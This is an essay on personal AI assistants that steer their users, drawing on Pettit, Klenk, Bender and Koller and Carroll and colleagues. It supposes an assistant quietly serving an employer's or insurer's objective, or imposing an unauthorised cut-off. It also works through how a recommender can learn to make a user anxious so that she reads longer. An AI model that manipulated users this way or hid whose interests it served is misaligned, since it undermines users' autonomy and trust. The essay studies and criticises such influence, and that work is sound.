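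Crawford is more concerned with trust. Companies design agents to sound human and to seem to be on the user's side, and people give much more access to something that feels like a friend, especially if they are lonely. She thinks this gives the companies far more power than advertising cookies did, because the agent influences how its user sees a situation as well as what they buy.

One objection is that people have long accepted influence from doctors, coaches and friends. A good doctor may choose the argument most likely to persuade a particular patient to stop smoking, and a running coach decides when and how a runner trains. Hardly anyone thinks this makes patients and runners more likely to obey the next person who tries to influence them. On this view, an assistant only extends a familiar kind of help to people who could not afford a coach.

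An assistant probably doesn't know or influence its user more than every earlier adviser did. Ruth's sister, for example, probably knows her better than any software does and has more influence over her. The comparison with earlier advisers is weaker for reach. A doctor sees Ruth a few times a year about one part of her life and answers to a professional body. Her friends disagree with one another, so she hears several opinions. But when a company rewrites its assistant's instructions, the advice that millions of people get changes overnight, and in the same direction.

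Influence over many people matters even if the effect on each is slight. Benn and Lazar (2022), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, examine systems that gather data about people, analyse it with AI and use the results to steer what each person does. They conclude that online advertising mostly has small effects on individuals, and that talk of "remote control" is exaggerated. They are concerned about "stochastic manipulation", where an intervention is unlikely to change any one person's behaviour but has a noticeable effect on a group. If an assistant favoured one candidate and changed one vote in every 200 among ten million users, each user would have a 99.5% chance of voting as they would have anyway, but 50,000 votes would change. Benn and Lazar's evidence comes from advertisements and feeds, which people trust less than an assistant, so it may understate how much assistants affect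 individuals.

### From one accepted step to the next

Frischmann and Selinger use "techno-social engineering" to mean the ways technology and social forces together shape how people think, perceive and act. They call it creeping when it spreads in small steps. The American driver's licence, for example, began as proof that someone could legally drive. People later showed it to buy alcohol, and then to pass counterterrorism checks at airports. Similarly, drivers welcomed live directions from satellite navigation, which made it normal for a phone to record its owner's location all day. Frischmann and Selinger think an app for tracking friends would have met far more resistance if it had been the first commercial use of the technology.

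Their fullest examples come from education. In 2016 Oral Roberts University drew criticism for requiring students to buy and wear Fitbits, wristbands that record exercise, for a physical education course. The data counted for up to 20% of the grade. The privacy objections soon faded, because the university had collected similar information on paper for years and had consent forms and an opt-out. One of the two authors also describes how his son came home from first grade delighted that the school had picked him to wear an activity watch, which the boy saw as a prize. The children were to keep the watches on for nine days, even in bed and in the shower. Other people became uneasy only when the father wrote to the school district and called the programme "child surveillance", a phrase nobody had yet used. Even then, little changed apart from better disclosure and consent.

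Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the economist and the legal scholar who made the word "nudge" famous, are impatient with slippery slope arguments. Thaler calls the fear behind them "nudgephobia" and says that people should judge each proposal on its merits, since anybody can invent a disaster that it might lead to. Frischmann and Selinger answer that a slippery slope argument is sound if it names a plausible mechanism that leads from each step to the next and explains why the mechanism deserves attention. The mechanism they propose is that accepting one step changes what people compare the next one with. They imagine a school that has used activity watches for several years and now proposes sensors to measure whether pupils are paying attention. Parents who would once have compared the sensors with no monitoring now compare them with the watches.

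This is plausible, but Frischmann and Selinger chose cases in which the slide had already happened. Their lead example can also be read another way. A commentary published by Data & Society, an American research institute, suggests that people were actually angry that the university graded students on their fitness, which it had done before Fitbits existed. And familiarity does not always bring acceptance. Facebook's users had been used to ranked feeds for years, but they still protested loudly when they learned in 2014 that the company had altered nearly 700,000 feeds to test whether moods spread. Facebook then set up an internal review of such research. To test the claim properly, a researcher could offer some people gradually stronger interventions and others the strongest one at the start, then compare how many in each group accept the strongest one.

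Even a positive result would need interpreting. If Ruth gives her assistant more freedom because it has done well so far, she is learning from experience, as she would with a new colleague. The critics' case requires acceptance that goes beyond what the evidence justifies. For example, Ruth might let her assistant move her savings because it sorts her messages well, even though she has no evidence that it can handle money.

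The most serious objection to the critics is that influence is unavoidable and the present kind is worse than an assistant's would be. In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), Sunstein argues that AI could help people with decisions in which they lack information or are biased against their own future interests. Someone buying a car may give too little weight to ten years of fuel bills. A "choice engine" would recommend a car with those costs in mind, and the buyer could refuse. Sunstein accepts that a self-interested company could build one that exploits the same biases. But somebody already arranges the options that people see, and, as the advocates of guardian assistants point out, if Ruth turns down the assistant, the feeds will still influence her.

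Frischmann and Selinger can agree that it is rational for Ruth to accept. They compare the situation to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding a sheep to a shared pasture, but together the herders ruin it. The comparison holds only if Ruth's choice harms other people. It might do so once assistants are so common that employers, banks and surgeries assume everyone has one, because her neighbour would then be at a disadvantage for refusing. Judging one assistant at a time leaves out that harm, though nobody yet knows how large it would be.

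### The 8 p.m. cut-off

Suppose Ruth has switched off her home internet by 8 p.m. on 23 of the last 25 weekdays. Her assistant estimates about a 92% chance that she will do it again, and one evening it switches the connection off for her. It notifies her that the internet is off as usual and gives her a button to restore it. She is pleased, because she would have switched it off herself.

Ruth used to decide this every evening, and now she has to act only if she disagrees. The change also removes the best way to check the assistant's prediction. Before, an evening online counted as evidence against it. Now the log shows the internet going off at eight every night unless Ruth presses the button, and she may leave the button alone because she is tired or because the film wasn't very good. After a month the log may show perfect agreement, some of which the assistant produced.

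Now suppose that Ruth's employer provides the assistant and sets the rule, because rested staff make fewer mistakes. The cut-off is usually still at eight, with the same message, but on the night before a stocktake it comes at 7.40. Ruth might notice that it is twenty minutes early, and if the message says truthfully that she has an early start, she might be grateful. Nothing on her screen shows that the rule now protects her evening for its effect on her work. She would find out on a night when what she wants from her evening conflicts with her work, for example when her father is upset and wants a long video call.

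An insurer might offer Ruth a discount for accepting the same cut-off, on the theory that people who sleep more claim less. She would notice the discount, but unless somebody told her, she would not know that the insurer logs each press of the restore button and uses the total to set next year's premium. The button still looks the same, but pressing it now costs her money. Frischmann and Selinger note that insurers already want to set rates from data that customers collect about themselves, and that many employers run monitoring programmes.

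A state could make the cut-off the default in every home to improve public health. Ruth would be most likely to notice this version when it began, because newspapers would report it and politicians would argue about it. Later uses would attract less attention. Officials who wanted few objections to the bypass could leave the rule unchanged and close the online consultation at nine. A public version might also not be separate from a private one. bidt, a German research institute, has gathered data on government nudge units in eight countries. Its *Nudge Units and Data-Driven Nudging* says that data-driven nudging usually requires governments to work with private companies, such as telecommunications providers.

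On most evenings Ruth, her employer, her insurer and her government would all choose eight o'clock, so she can learn almost nothing about whose objective the assistant serves by watching what it does. To find out, she would have to notice the few evenings when their interests differ and know what the assistant would have done if it were still working for her.

### Can the user see the change and leave?

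Defenders of personalised assistants reply that the user sets the objective and can leave. Nobody forces Ruth to keep an assistant that has started to work for an insurer. Yeung considers a version of this reply from the lawyer Eric Goldman, who argued that biased search engines need not worry anyone, because competitors would appear and serve people better. She answers that users can rarely detect what a system has left out, that most of them do not understand how its algorithms work, and that a few companies dominate the market. Ruth will switch to a competitor if her assistant gives her bad advice that she can recognise, but an article it never showed her gives her no reason to leave.

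Yeung also finds consent inadequate. She cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy one accepts would take 244 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a day. Even a diligent reader could not agree to uses that the company has not thought of yet, and much of the value of large collections of data lies in such uses. Yeung also distinguishes permission to process someone's data from permission to deceive them. She imagines a cafeteria manager who puts up a sign explaining that the healthier dishes are at the front because many customers want help in choosing them. The sign may overcome the objection that the arrangement is manipulative, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere, but it may also make the arrangement less effective. A cut-off that Ruth requested avoids this problem because she already knows what it is for.

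Companies would also have a reason to add another objective. In December 2024 two Cambridge researchers, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, warned of an "intention economy". They defined it, according to Fast Company Middle East, as "a digital marketplace for commodified signals of 'intent'". Feeds sell attention, whereas an assistant in this market would work out from conversation what people were planning and sell that forecast, perhaps before they had made up their minds. The University of Cambridge's summary of the paper gives the example of an assistant that remembers its user feeling overworked and offers to book a cinema ticket they had talked about. A considerate assistant might make the same offer even if no cinema had paid for it.

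According to the university, the researchers regard this market as only an industry "aspiration" so far. The early signs they cite include OpenAI's 2023 appeal for data that express human intention and Apple's tools that help Siri predict what a user will do next. These are weak evidence of such a market, because an assistant has to understand people's intentions to be useful. They show that companies are building this ability, but not whether any of them will sell what they learn with it.

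There is therefore a strong case that an assistant could start serving someone else's interests without its user noticing, at least where no legal or technical checks would expose the change. The argument fails for a user who controls the assistant's objective, for instance by running the software on her own machine and reading its instructions. Very few people do that, and those who use an assistant to save effort are unlikely to.

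### Why a benevolent assistant can still dominate

So far the argument has been about what an assistant's controller might do later. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object even if the controller never does anything wrong. In *Republicanism* (1997) he holds that one party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, without having to take account of that person's interests or opinions. His standard case is a slave with a kindly master. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly unfree even if the master never interferes, since he lives as he likes only while the master's good mood lasts, and has every reason to keep the master happy. Pettit therefore rejects the view that being left alone is enough to make someone free.

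If a company can move Ruth's cut-off tonight for any reason it likes, it has power of this kind over her evenings, even if it has only ever used that power to help her sleep. A kinder company, or an assistant with a more accurate model of her, would improve what happens to her, but the company would still have this kind of power unless she could control how it was used.

*On the People's Terms* (Pettit, 2012) gives an example of such control. Someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard and tells the friend to return it only on 24 hours' notice. That evening the drinker demands the key and the friend refuses. The friend has interfered with the drinker but has not dominated them, because the drinker set the terms and can end the arrangement with a day's notice. An 8 p.m. rule that Ruth wrote, can read and can cancel with a day's notice has the same form. A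 rule that the assistant introduced because it predicted she would want it does not, even if the prediction was accurate, because she never authorised it.

On this definition, banks and electricity suppliers could also dominate their customers to some extent, which is one reason why customers have regulators, courts and contracts that make those companies answer for what they do. Domination is more serious the more of a person's life the power covers. Benn and Lazar reach a related conclusion without relying on Pettit. They argue that millions of separate clicks on "agree" do little to make the power of technology companies legitimate, because people never decided collectively that the companies should have it. They see no easy solution, since giving governments the same access would make already powerful bodies even more powerful.

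Pettit's objection applies even on the first evening, when Ruth is still suspicious of the assistant, so it doesn't depend on predicting that she will get used to it. Habit still matters to the objection, because regulators and courts usually act when somebody complains, and people seldom complain about what they no longer notice.

### Losing the occasion to object

Crawford predicts that AI agents will produce "a sense of comfort and ease that makes questioning them seem absurd". Frischmann and Selinger describe engineered complacency, in which people's surroundings train them not to examine new technology critically. Both descriptions combine two losses that can happen separately.

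When the assistant takes over a decision, Ruth loses a chance to have second thoughts. Frischmann and Selinger compare the Fitbit with a handwritten exercise log. A student who has jogged for 21 minutes has to decide whether to write 20, 21 or 25 in the log, which makes her think about honesty and how she wants her teacher to see her. The Fitbit is more accurate, but it removes the decision. Frischmann and Selinger would accept some cheating to let students keep making that decision.

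A user who can no longer tell good help from bad has lost a standard for judging her assistant. In a passage that Frischmann and Selinger quote, Sunstein concedes that London taxi drivers who learn the streets undergo physical changes in the brain, and that people who rely on satellite navigation may never develop the ability to find their own way. Someone who doesn't know the streets will not notice that her route passes a sponsor's shop. With an assistant, the standard at risk may be the user's own wishes. In an extract from their paper posted in the forum thread *LLMs, Chatbots*, Chaudhary and Penn use a borrowed phrase to say that such tools can act on what people "want to want". If that is right, Ruth's later approval of the 8 p.m. cut-off is poor evidence that it was good for her, because a year of early nights has helped to shape what she wants.

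An assistant might also affect which questions Ruth thinks of asking. The Shorenstein Center's *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects* speculates about a "curiosity graph", a map of how someone's questions develop, and about how a company could profit from steering them. Products now on sale are far from doing this. A more immediate problem is that asking the assistant is the easiest way for Ruth to check whether it is any good.

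The experience of social media counts against the strong form of this claim. After years of using feeds, people still criticise them bitterly, and some of those critics have proposed guardian assistants. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse: Resisting the Control Argument*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, draws on research into advertising and attention to dispute the idea that people have little or no control over such influence. Yet many people who dislike how companies use their data keep agreeing to it, out of what Benn and Lazar, following earlier researchers, call "digital resignation". Habit seems to have weakened people's willingness to act sooner than their ability to judge. That would be enough to support much of the critics' argument, because users who disapprove of a company's product but keep using it pose little threat to the company.

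An assistant may dull judgement more than a feed does, because it explains itself and gives advice, but the studies of repeated chatbot use that Li and colleagues cite lasted four weeks at most. Ruth could run her own experiment by having the assistant suspend the cut-off one evening a week. She would again have to decide when to stop, and the log would again contain evidence of what she does when left alone. If she still switches off at eight, the prediction was probably right, though by then she may be acting on a habit the assistant gave her. If she stays online until eleven, the result will be disputed, because the assistant's designers will say she needs the rule and its critics will say the rule never described her behaviour.

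## The reply that these systems lack understanding and moral reasoning

Advocates and critics of guardian assistants both assume that such systems can work well. People who deny that language models understand or reason morally disagree with both sides. They tell advocates that nobody should take guidance from a system that cannot know what is good for anyone, and they tell critics that there is less to fear because a system without intentions cannot manipulate anyone.

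The phrase "lacks understanding" can refer to four different claims: that the system doesn't understand language, that it doesn't understand its particular user, that it imitates moral reasoning without doing any, and that it doesn't care about its user and cannot answer for its advice. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a solicitor may understand every word a client says and still misjudge the client, and a fraudster may understand a victim better than her friends do without caring about her.

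### Language

The best-known argument about language comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They separate form, which is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, from meaning, which connects a form to something outside language. If E is the set of expressions and I is the set of things people intend to communicate, meaning is a relation

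M ⊆ E × I,

a collection of pairs (e, i) that match an expression with an intention it can convey. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. A system trained only to predict text sees a great many e's and never an i, so it has nothing from which to learn the pairing. More text doesn't help, because it only adds more e's.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who chat through an undersea telegraph cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts replying itself, which works well for small talk. When the islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages drew that reply before, and she takes it as meaningful. Later a bear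 chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are and cannot help. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it much the same question.

The octopus argument covers only systems trained purely on form, so the much better advice that current chatbots give about bears doesn't refute it. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, from records of which conversations succeeded, or from computer programs paired with tests of their output. Developers of current assistants use a good deal of such material, including images and people's ratings of replies. The argument doesn't show that this extra training isn't enough for understanding, so anyone who applies it to an assistant of 2026 has to show that separately.

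### The person

Bender and Koller point out that listeners combine what a sentence ordinarily means with what they know of the situation and what they guess about the speaker's state of mind. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", that person has to work out that it means putting a hand inside their coat. If Ruth writes "I'm fine, honestly", her sister may know that Ruth adds "honestly" only when she is exhausted.

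Critics object that the assistant has records of Ruth, whereas her sister has shared a life with her. Bender and Koller cite research in which toddlers learned the names of things from an adult who was attending to the same object, but not from a speaker behind a screen. Ruth's emails leave out what she decided not to say and what everyone in the family already knew. An assistant can fill these gaps with what people like her usually mean, which will be right on average but wrong about whatever makes her unusual. She also keeps having new things to say, so even a complete record would go out of date.

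But her sister also works from incomplete evidence, and she hasn't seen the sleep log. If Ruth's meaning is unclear, an assistant can ask her. This argument gives good reason to expect mistakes, but it doesn't show that there is anything about Ruth that software could never learn.

### Moral reasoning

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AI systems to mirrors. They reflect the human thought recorded in their training data, but they do not reason, just as a person's reflection does not think. If Ruth asks whether she may lie to her father, the model produces something like what people have tended to write about such lies. The answer can be very convincing because it reflects reasoning that people actually did. Vallor also worries that people who turn to these systems for guidance will keep repeating the past.

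Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, reach a similar view through the example of Geoff, who grew up eating mussels and thinks it acceptable. On a beach he finds animals that look like mussels but belong to an unknown species, and he decides to cook them. As he is about to drop them into boiling water, they say "cook me", which touches him so much that he may change his mind. Lara and Deckers argue that a computer could apply Geoff's rule about mussels, but only by criteria that somebody had fixed in advance. It could not recognise on its own that a new fact mattered morally, because that takes emotional sensitivity, and they know of no computer that shows any sensitivity to people's moral interests.

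The example is dated, because a current language model told about the talking shellfish would almost certainly advise Geoff to turn off the heat, even though nobody wrote a rule about them. But Vallor's mirror could also explain this answer, since stories are full of talking animals that the hero spares. The model may give the right answer for the reasons that make it right, or because similar answers usually follow similar words in the text it learned from.

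### Caring and answering for advice

Even if an assistant understood English, ethics and its user, it would lose nothing if she took its advice and regretted it. This doesn't matter with a weather forecast, which only needs to be right. On one view, though, a good moral adviser also has to grasp the reasons for the advice and answer for them. If a friend tells Ruth not to lie to her father, she can ask why, and the friend has to defend the advice or withdraw it. If it turns out badly, the friend has to face her. An assistant can produce a defence and an apology, but it loses nothing by giving either. Ruth might sue the company, but it would be answering for advice that nobody there had thought about.

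Yet people have always taken moral advice from books whose authors are long dead. If Ruth can read a reason, see that it is a good one and act on it, its source matters little. The source matters more when she acts on advice without seeing the reasons, and most when a filter holds back a message she doesn't know exists. The objection is therefore stronger against an assistant that decides for her than against one that gives her reasons.

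### What evidence could settle

Functionalists reject an assumption behind much of this reply, that real understanding is something beyond what a system can do. They define a mental state by what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it produces. On this view, if a system can pick out coconuts in photographs, plan a catapult, and change the plan on learning that the rope has rotted, it understands the words "coconut", "catapult" and "rope", whatever it is made of. The system's internal states matter too. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, cite evidence that language models trained only on transcripts of a board game can learn to represent the state of the board, which appears nowhere in the transcripts. If researchers altered that representation and the model's moves changed to match, a functionalist would have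 good grounds for saying that the model understood the position.

The classic objection is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, which Bender and Koller also discuss. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules in a library of books. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle holds that nothing inside it does. Functionalists often reply that the whole room understands, even if the person in it doesn't. Both sides agree about every answer the room gives, so testing its answers could not settle the disagreement.

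Part of Bender and Koller's case can be tested, because they predict that a sensitive enough test would expose any system trained only on form. But they also consider programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without example translations. If these programs came to match those trained on real translations, Bender and Koller would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Since their claim is compatible with such a success, it is little help in judging whether Ruth can rely on an assistant to explain her father's prescription.

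It is easier to test whether an assistant understands Ruth. Researchers can ask the assistant and Ruth's sister what Ruth will do, or what she meant, in situations unlike any on record, and compare their answers. They can test moral reasoning in part by changing the morally relevant facts of a case while keeping the wording almost the same, then changing the wording while keeping the facts, and seeing which change alters the answers. Researchers have begun running both kinds of test. Neither would show whether a model feels anything for Ruth, or whether moral advice needs an adviser who does. Lawmakers partly decide whether anyone has to answer for bad advice, since they can make companies liable for it.

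### An adviser that applies the user's own values

How much an assistant needs to understand depends on its job. Two designs that predate capable chatbots are meant to give moral help without being presented as morally wise.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, begin with someone who wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin will go. People often fall short of their own standards because they lack time and information. The software advisor they propose would gather the facts, apply the user's criteria and rank the options. They adapt it from the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can hold them all in mind at once, has no stake or passions in the matter, and is consistent. Firth's observer gives the same verdict for everyone, while the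 advisor's verdicts take the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do x". Users who cannot state their principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the software would work out rules from their answers. They could also choose a ready-made version, such as one that Catholic experts have helped to program.

This is a good answer to the charge that software cannot know what is good, because the user supplies the values. It works well for the cup. But suppose that Ruth's father is growing forgetful and refuses to move into a care home, and her sister suggests telling him that the stay is only for two weeks. Ruth has told the advisor that she values honesty and her father's safety. The advisor has to decide whether "two weeks" is a lie if she might really bring him home, and how much his refusal counts on days when he forgets having made it. Her principles don't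 settle either point, and working out what they imply here takes the kind of judgement that Lara and Deckers say a computer lacks. The objection therefore still holds when the advisor applies her values.

Giubilini and Savulescu also want experts to install "moral filters" that would, for example, stop the advisor recommending killing or theft. They accept that the filters would make it unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing would be right. They argue that people use emotions as quick substitutes for calculation and as signals of what deserves attention, and that software could do both jobs with less bias. It might also warn a user whose low blood sugar makes her likely to lose her temper. They concede that it cannot replace the feeling of approval that, on some theories, a person needs to endorse advice.

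That division of labour is sensible as long as the advisor does only its own part. Giubilini and Savulescu hope it will do more, and think it could help people develop their own moral codes towards more objective ones, as "a moral adviser and perhaps even persuader". To do that, it would need a standard of better and worse that didn't come from the user, and the doubt about whether software can have such a standard would then fully apply.

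### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers object that the user of an advisor of this kind gets little practice in moral reasoning, because she only has to accept or reject the result. They also argue that she is unlikely to question her values once she has entered them. They cite Vallor's work on "moral deskilling", the loss of moral skill through disuse.

Their alternative borrows from Socrates, who tested other people's definitions instead of offering his own. The user proposes an answer first, and the assistant, which isn't programmed with a set of values, examines it. It checks her factual claims, asks what she means by important words, points out fallacies and contradictions, tells her what the main ethical theories and common opinion hold, and warns her if she is too tired to decide well. Once she has decided, it can advise her on how to carry out the decision. If Ruth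 proposed to tell her father about the two weeks, it might ask what she means by "temporary", whether she has any evidence that he would settle in that time, and whether her reason fits with what she said last month about being honest with him.

An assistant designed this way needs less moral knowledge than one that gives advice. A bad question does less harm than a bad verdict, since Ruth can ignore it. She might benefit even from questions asked without understanding. ELIZA, a program from 1966, mostly turned what people typed back into questions, and some users became attached to it. But an assistant could ask hundreds of questions about a frightened old man and a care home, and one that doesn't know what matters may spend the evening on Ruth's logic and never ask what the man is afraid of.

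Questions can also push the user towards a view. One of Lara and Deckers's examples, "Do you know that this is not a common value?", presses the user towards the majority. They want algorithms that keep the assistant from favouring any ethical theory, but choosing which question to ask next reflects some view of what is relevant. *AI Moral Enhancement* proposes using several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different wisdom tradition. This doesn't remove the slant, but it lets the user compare different slants.

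Lara and Deckers argue that computers can only mimic moral judgement, yet they predict that a Socratic assistant could sway people more than any human adviser. Users would trust its record, designers could match its personality to theirs, and the decision would feel like the user's own. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) later argued that AI would improve people more than human teaching does only if it aimed at their capacity to decide reflectively and did not try to influence their behaviour directly. Asking questions does not guarantee this. A company could train an assistant to ask whichever questions most often led people to a particular conclusion, and each user would believe they had reached it unaided. Although the Socratic assistant withstands the charge of lacking wisdom better than the advisor does, its potential influence is a greater concern.

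### Manipulation without intention

The reassuring part of the reply, that these systems cannot manipulate their users, relies on a common account of manipulation. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) hold that manipulators influence people's decisions covertly and on purpose, by exploiting their weaknesses. On this account, software cannot manipulate anyone if it has no purposes.

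A system that lacks understanding can still change what people do. In Facebook's experiment on moods, the researchers sorted posts by counting positive and negative words, which requires no understanding, and users who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote slightly gloomier ones. The dispute is over whether to call such effects manipulation, which matters because the word implies blame and appears in laws.

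One way to keep the requirement of intention is to look for the intention in people. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing intention to an AI from its designers, from the purpose of the product, from its user, or from effects that somebody could have foreseen, as courts do in cases of negligence. This works when a company knew what it was building. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), which summarises a paper by Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, describes a case where nobody knew. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, and without the engineer wanting it, the algorithm shows users of every political persuasion videos that call for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic and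 others appalled, but both groups keep watching.

Pepp and her co-authors want to say that the algorithm manipulates these viewers, but they can't simply drop intention from the definition. In their counterexample, Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly longs for a drink. The stranger has bypassed his reasoning but has not manipulated him. They therefore count a feature that tends to bypass people's reasoning as manipulative only if this tendency helps to explain why the feature is there. The stranger's face would look the same whatever its effect on Daniel, but the algorithm shows insurrection videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would have rationally chosen to.

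In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk objects to a different part of the usual account, its claim that manipulation has to be hidden. He imagines a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. If manipulation had to be hidden, the advertisements would stop being manipulative once she noticed the targeting, and victims who failed to notice would bear some of the blame. In Klenk's view, people manipulate when they try to get someone to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. This definition requires an aim, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) Klenk allows a function to take its place. YouTube's "watch next" system, for example, has the function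 of keeping people watching, and it doesn't choose videos based on whether they give people a reason to stay.

On Klenk's account, a lack of understanding makes the charge of manipulation worse. Klenk suspects that most machines cannot grasp what it is for one thing to be a reason for another. If so, they face an obstacle in principle to influencing anyone without manipulating them. The assistant in the earlier example had six good reasons for Ruth to stop reading, and it chose the one about her health because that was the most likely to work. For Klenk, the truth of that reason is no defence if the assistant would just as readily have used any other sentence that got her to bed. A designer might get round the obstacle by choosing the method for the machine, for instance by having it show Ruth her sleep log because the log is good evidence.

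Klenk's broad account of manipulation covers most selling and much of what parents say to small children. He accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, but he lists the risk of calling too many AI systems manipulative among the unsolved problems. Such a wide definition makes the label less alarming, so critics who rely on it need a separate argument that a particular influence does harm.

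Carroll and colleagues explain how a system could learn to manipulate when nobody meant it to. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the system's reward in training. At step x, a recommender observes the user's state s_x, shows an item a_x and collects a reward r_x. The item can also change the user, and so affect later rewards:

a_x → s_{x+1} → r_{x+1}.

A system trained to maximise only the immediate reward gains nothing by changing the user, but one trained to maximise the total r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n can. Suppose, with invented figures, that one kind of article keeps Ruth reading for 20 minutes every evening and leaves her as she was. Another kind holds her for only 12 minutes on the first evening, but makes her anxious enough to read for 24 minutes on each evening afterwards. A system trained to maximise her reading time on a single evening chooses the first kind,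 but one trained to maximise it over a week chooses the second, because 12 + 6 × 24 = 156 minutes, against 140. It can make this choice using only a record of her reading times, without any concept of anxiety.

A system's incentives don't determine whether it manipulates. With too little data or training, it may never learn that making Ruth anxious keeps her reading. A language model can also pick up manipulative phrases by imitating human writing, whether or not they earn it any reward. Carroll and colleagues therefore say a system has "intent" when it reliably acts on its incentives, meaning that its behaviour makes sense as planning towards an objective. They state that this implies nothing about minds or moral status and does not excuse designers. A researcher could test for such intent by changing the setting so that articles that make Ruth anxious no longer keep her reading. If the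 system then finds something else that does, its earlier choice was probably not an accident.

Designers can also weaken the incentive itself by penalising the system for changing its user, or by having it plan as if nothing it showed her could alter her state. In the example, a system that planned this way would predict 12 minutes from the anxious articles every evening and would not choose them, whether or not it understood them.

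## Which of a user's wants should the assistant serve?

An assistant with no incentive to change its user still has to decide which of the user's wants to serve. Suppose that Neil, who is addicted to betting on football, tells his assistant on Tuesday morning, with the rent due, that he wants to give up betting for good. On Friday night, he asks it to find him better odds for Saturday's matches. If the assistant finds the odds, it helps him lose money he has said he doesn't want to risk. If it refuses, it overrules an adult about a legal use of his own money.

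Most people would probably side with Tuesday's Neil, but an assistant should not always hold its users to the resolutions they make when calm. Miriam was calm in January when she asked her assistant to help her keep praying and to steer her away from arguments that unsettled her. By September she had lost her religious faith and wanted help telling her parents. If the assistant held her to her January request, it would be helping to trap her. The same problem arises with someone who wants help saving a marriage in spring and leaving it in autumn.

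### Five standards and their failures

The simplest standard is to do what the user asks now. This respects the user, and anyone can check whether the assistant did it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel recalls King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Working out what the user meant would have helped Midas, but Neil means exactly what he says on Friday. Gabriel also points out that even a clear intention can be irrational or misinformed.

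Serving stated goals would protect Neil from Friday's impulse, but it would fail Miriam once her goals had changed. The goals a user states also depend on how the assistant asks. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences as they state them. People favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by its death rate, although the odds are the same. Neil may well give one answer if the assistant asks whether he still wants to protect the rent money, and another if it asks whether he fancies some fun this weekend.

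An assistant could ignore what people say and infer their wants from what they do. But Neil's betting, like the missed dose of medicine, could have several explanations. Gabriel adds that behaviour reveals little about situations a person has rarely faced, such as an emergency. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may reconcile themselves to having little. An assistant that learned from their choices would keep offering them little.

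Neil's behaviour can contradict his goals even if he never changes his mind. Economists often describe impatience with the formula

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is what something is worth when it arrives, D is the delay in days, k measures impatience and V is its value now. Suppose that a night's betting is worth 50 to Neil, that having the rent money five days later is worth 80, and that k is 1. Ten days before the match, he values the betting at 50/11, or about 4.5, and the rent money at 80/16, or 5, so he plans not to bet. On the night, the betting is worth 50 and the rent money only 80/6, or about 13. The same formula produces both rankings, and nothing in it shows which one he would stand by.

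Later endorsement, the standard that Forethought favours, would let Miriam judge in September what the assistant did in January. It also counts in the assistant's favour any help that people resent at the time but value afterwards. Its weakness is that the assistant may have influenced the person judging it.

The remaining standard is what the user would want if they were rational and knew all the facts. A fully informed Neil would know that the bookmaker's margin makes him lose on average. But Gabriel notes, following David Hume, that a person can be fully informed, reason soundly and still have any aim, including self-harm, so Neil might bet for the thrill even then. Some philosophers hold that a rational person would not choose a worthless aim, such as spending a lifetime counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which aims are worthless. The standard is even harder to apply to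 Miriam, because the assistant would have to settle whether God exists before it could work out what she would want if fully informed.

Gabriel also considers having AI serve a person's well-being instead of their wants. On most accounts, well-being includes health, security, relationships and autonomy. By that standard, the answer is clear for Neil's rent but not for Miriam, who stands to lose a community however she weighs that loss against living by her beliefs.

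Kanwal and Tran's account of preferences helps explain why no single standard works. They distinguish four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. Neil's layers conflict, and on most days he knows which one he would like to act on. Miriam's identity is changing, so an assistant that always served her deepest commitments would still have to decide whether to serve those she held in January or those she held in September.

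### When the assistant can change the person who judges it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. In the usual model, a Markov decision process, taking action a in situation s leads to a new situation s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′), and the function R never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers everything that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change this state too:

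T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

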